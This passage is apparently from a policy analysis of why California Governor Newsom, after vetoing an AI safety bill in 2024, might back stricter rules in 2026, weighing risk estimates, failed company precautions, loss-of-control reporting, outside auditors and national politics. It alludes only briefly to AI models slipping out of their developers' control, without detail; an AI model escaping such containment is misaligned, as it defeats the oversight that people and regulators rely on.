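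A higher estimate of the risk could be enough to make a governor who vetoed one rule accept a stricter one. Suppose that in 2024 he thought a $100 billion catastrophe had a 0.5% chance of happening each year, and that a rule costing $150 million a year would reduce that chance by a fifth. The expected benefit is $100 million a year, so he vetoes the rule. Two years later he puts the chance at 1.5%. The expected benefit is now $300 million a year, and he would accept even a stricter rule that costs $250 million and works no better. In 2024 he could still have sincerely explained his veto by objecting only to the first rule's cost and aim.

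The incidents may also have changed the governor's view of what a rule could achieve. They showed that companies' own precautions had failed and, in the German case, that a company might not disclose a failure. Someone who had trusted companies to contain their models would now expect audits and compulsory reports to prevent more harm than they had previously thought. They would have changed their mind about regulatory design, even if their estimate of the underlying danger had stayed the same.

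Politics had shifted the same way at the same time, so a governor with national ambitions had little to lose in 2026 by being strict. The attacks had frightened the public, and the largest developers were now asking for some of the rules themselves, so Newsom would alienate fewer allies by supporting them. He could also contrast himself with Trump, whom his office accused of leaving AI companies to police themselves. That contrast looked overdrawn two weeks later. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that by then a White House group had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. They also describe three serious bills in Congress that would let the federal government block dangerous models, none of which would displace stronger state laws.

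The same hacks supplied both the evidence of danger and the political pressure to act, so we can't cleanly separate the two. The evidence seems to explain more of what Newsom asked for. Alarm alone could have led him to ask for a simple kill switch, but his order also asked about loss-of-control reports and outside evaluators, which address what went wrong that year. Politics may explain more of the timing and of his choice to present the report as a rebuke to Trump. In either case, the 2024 veto doesn't seem to have been a judgment on the bill's design alone. His position evidently depended on how large and how well proven the danger was, or on how many voters were worried about it, though his veto message didn't say that it depended on either.
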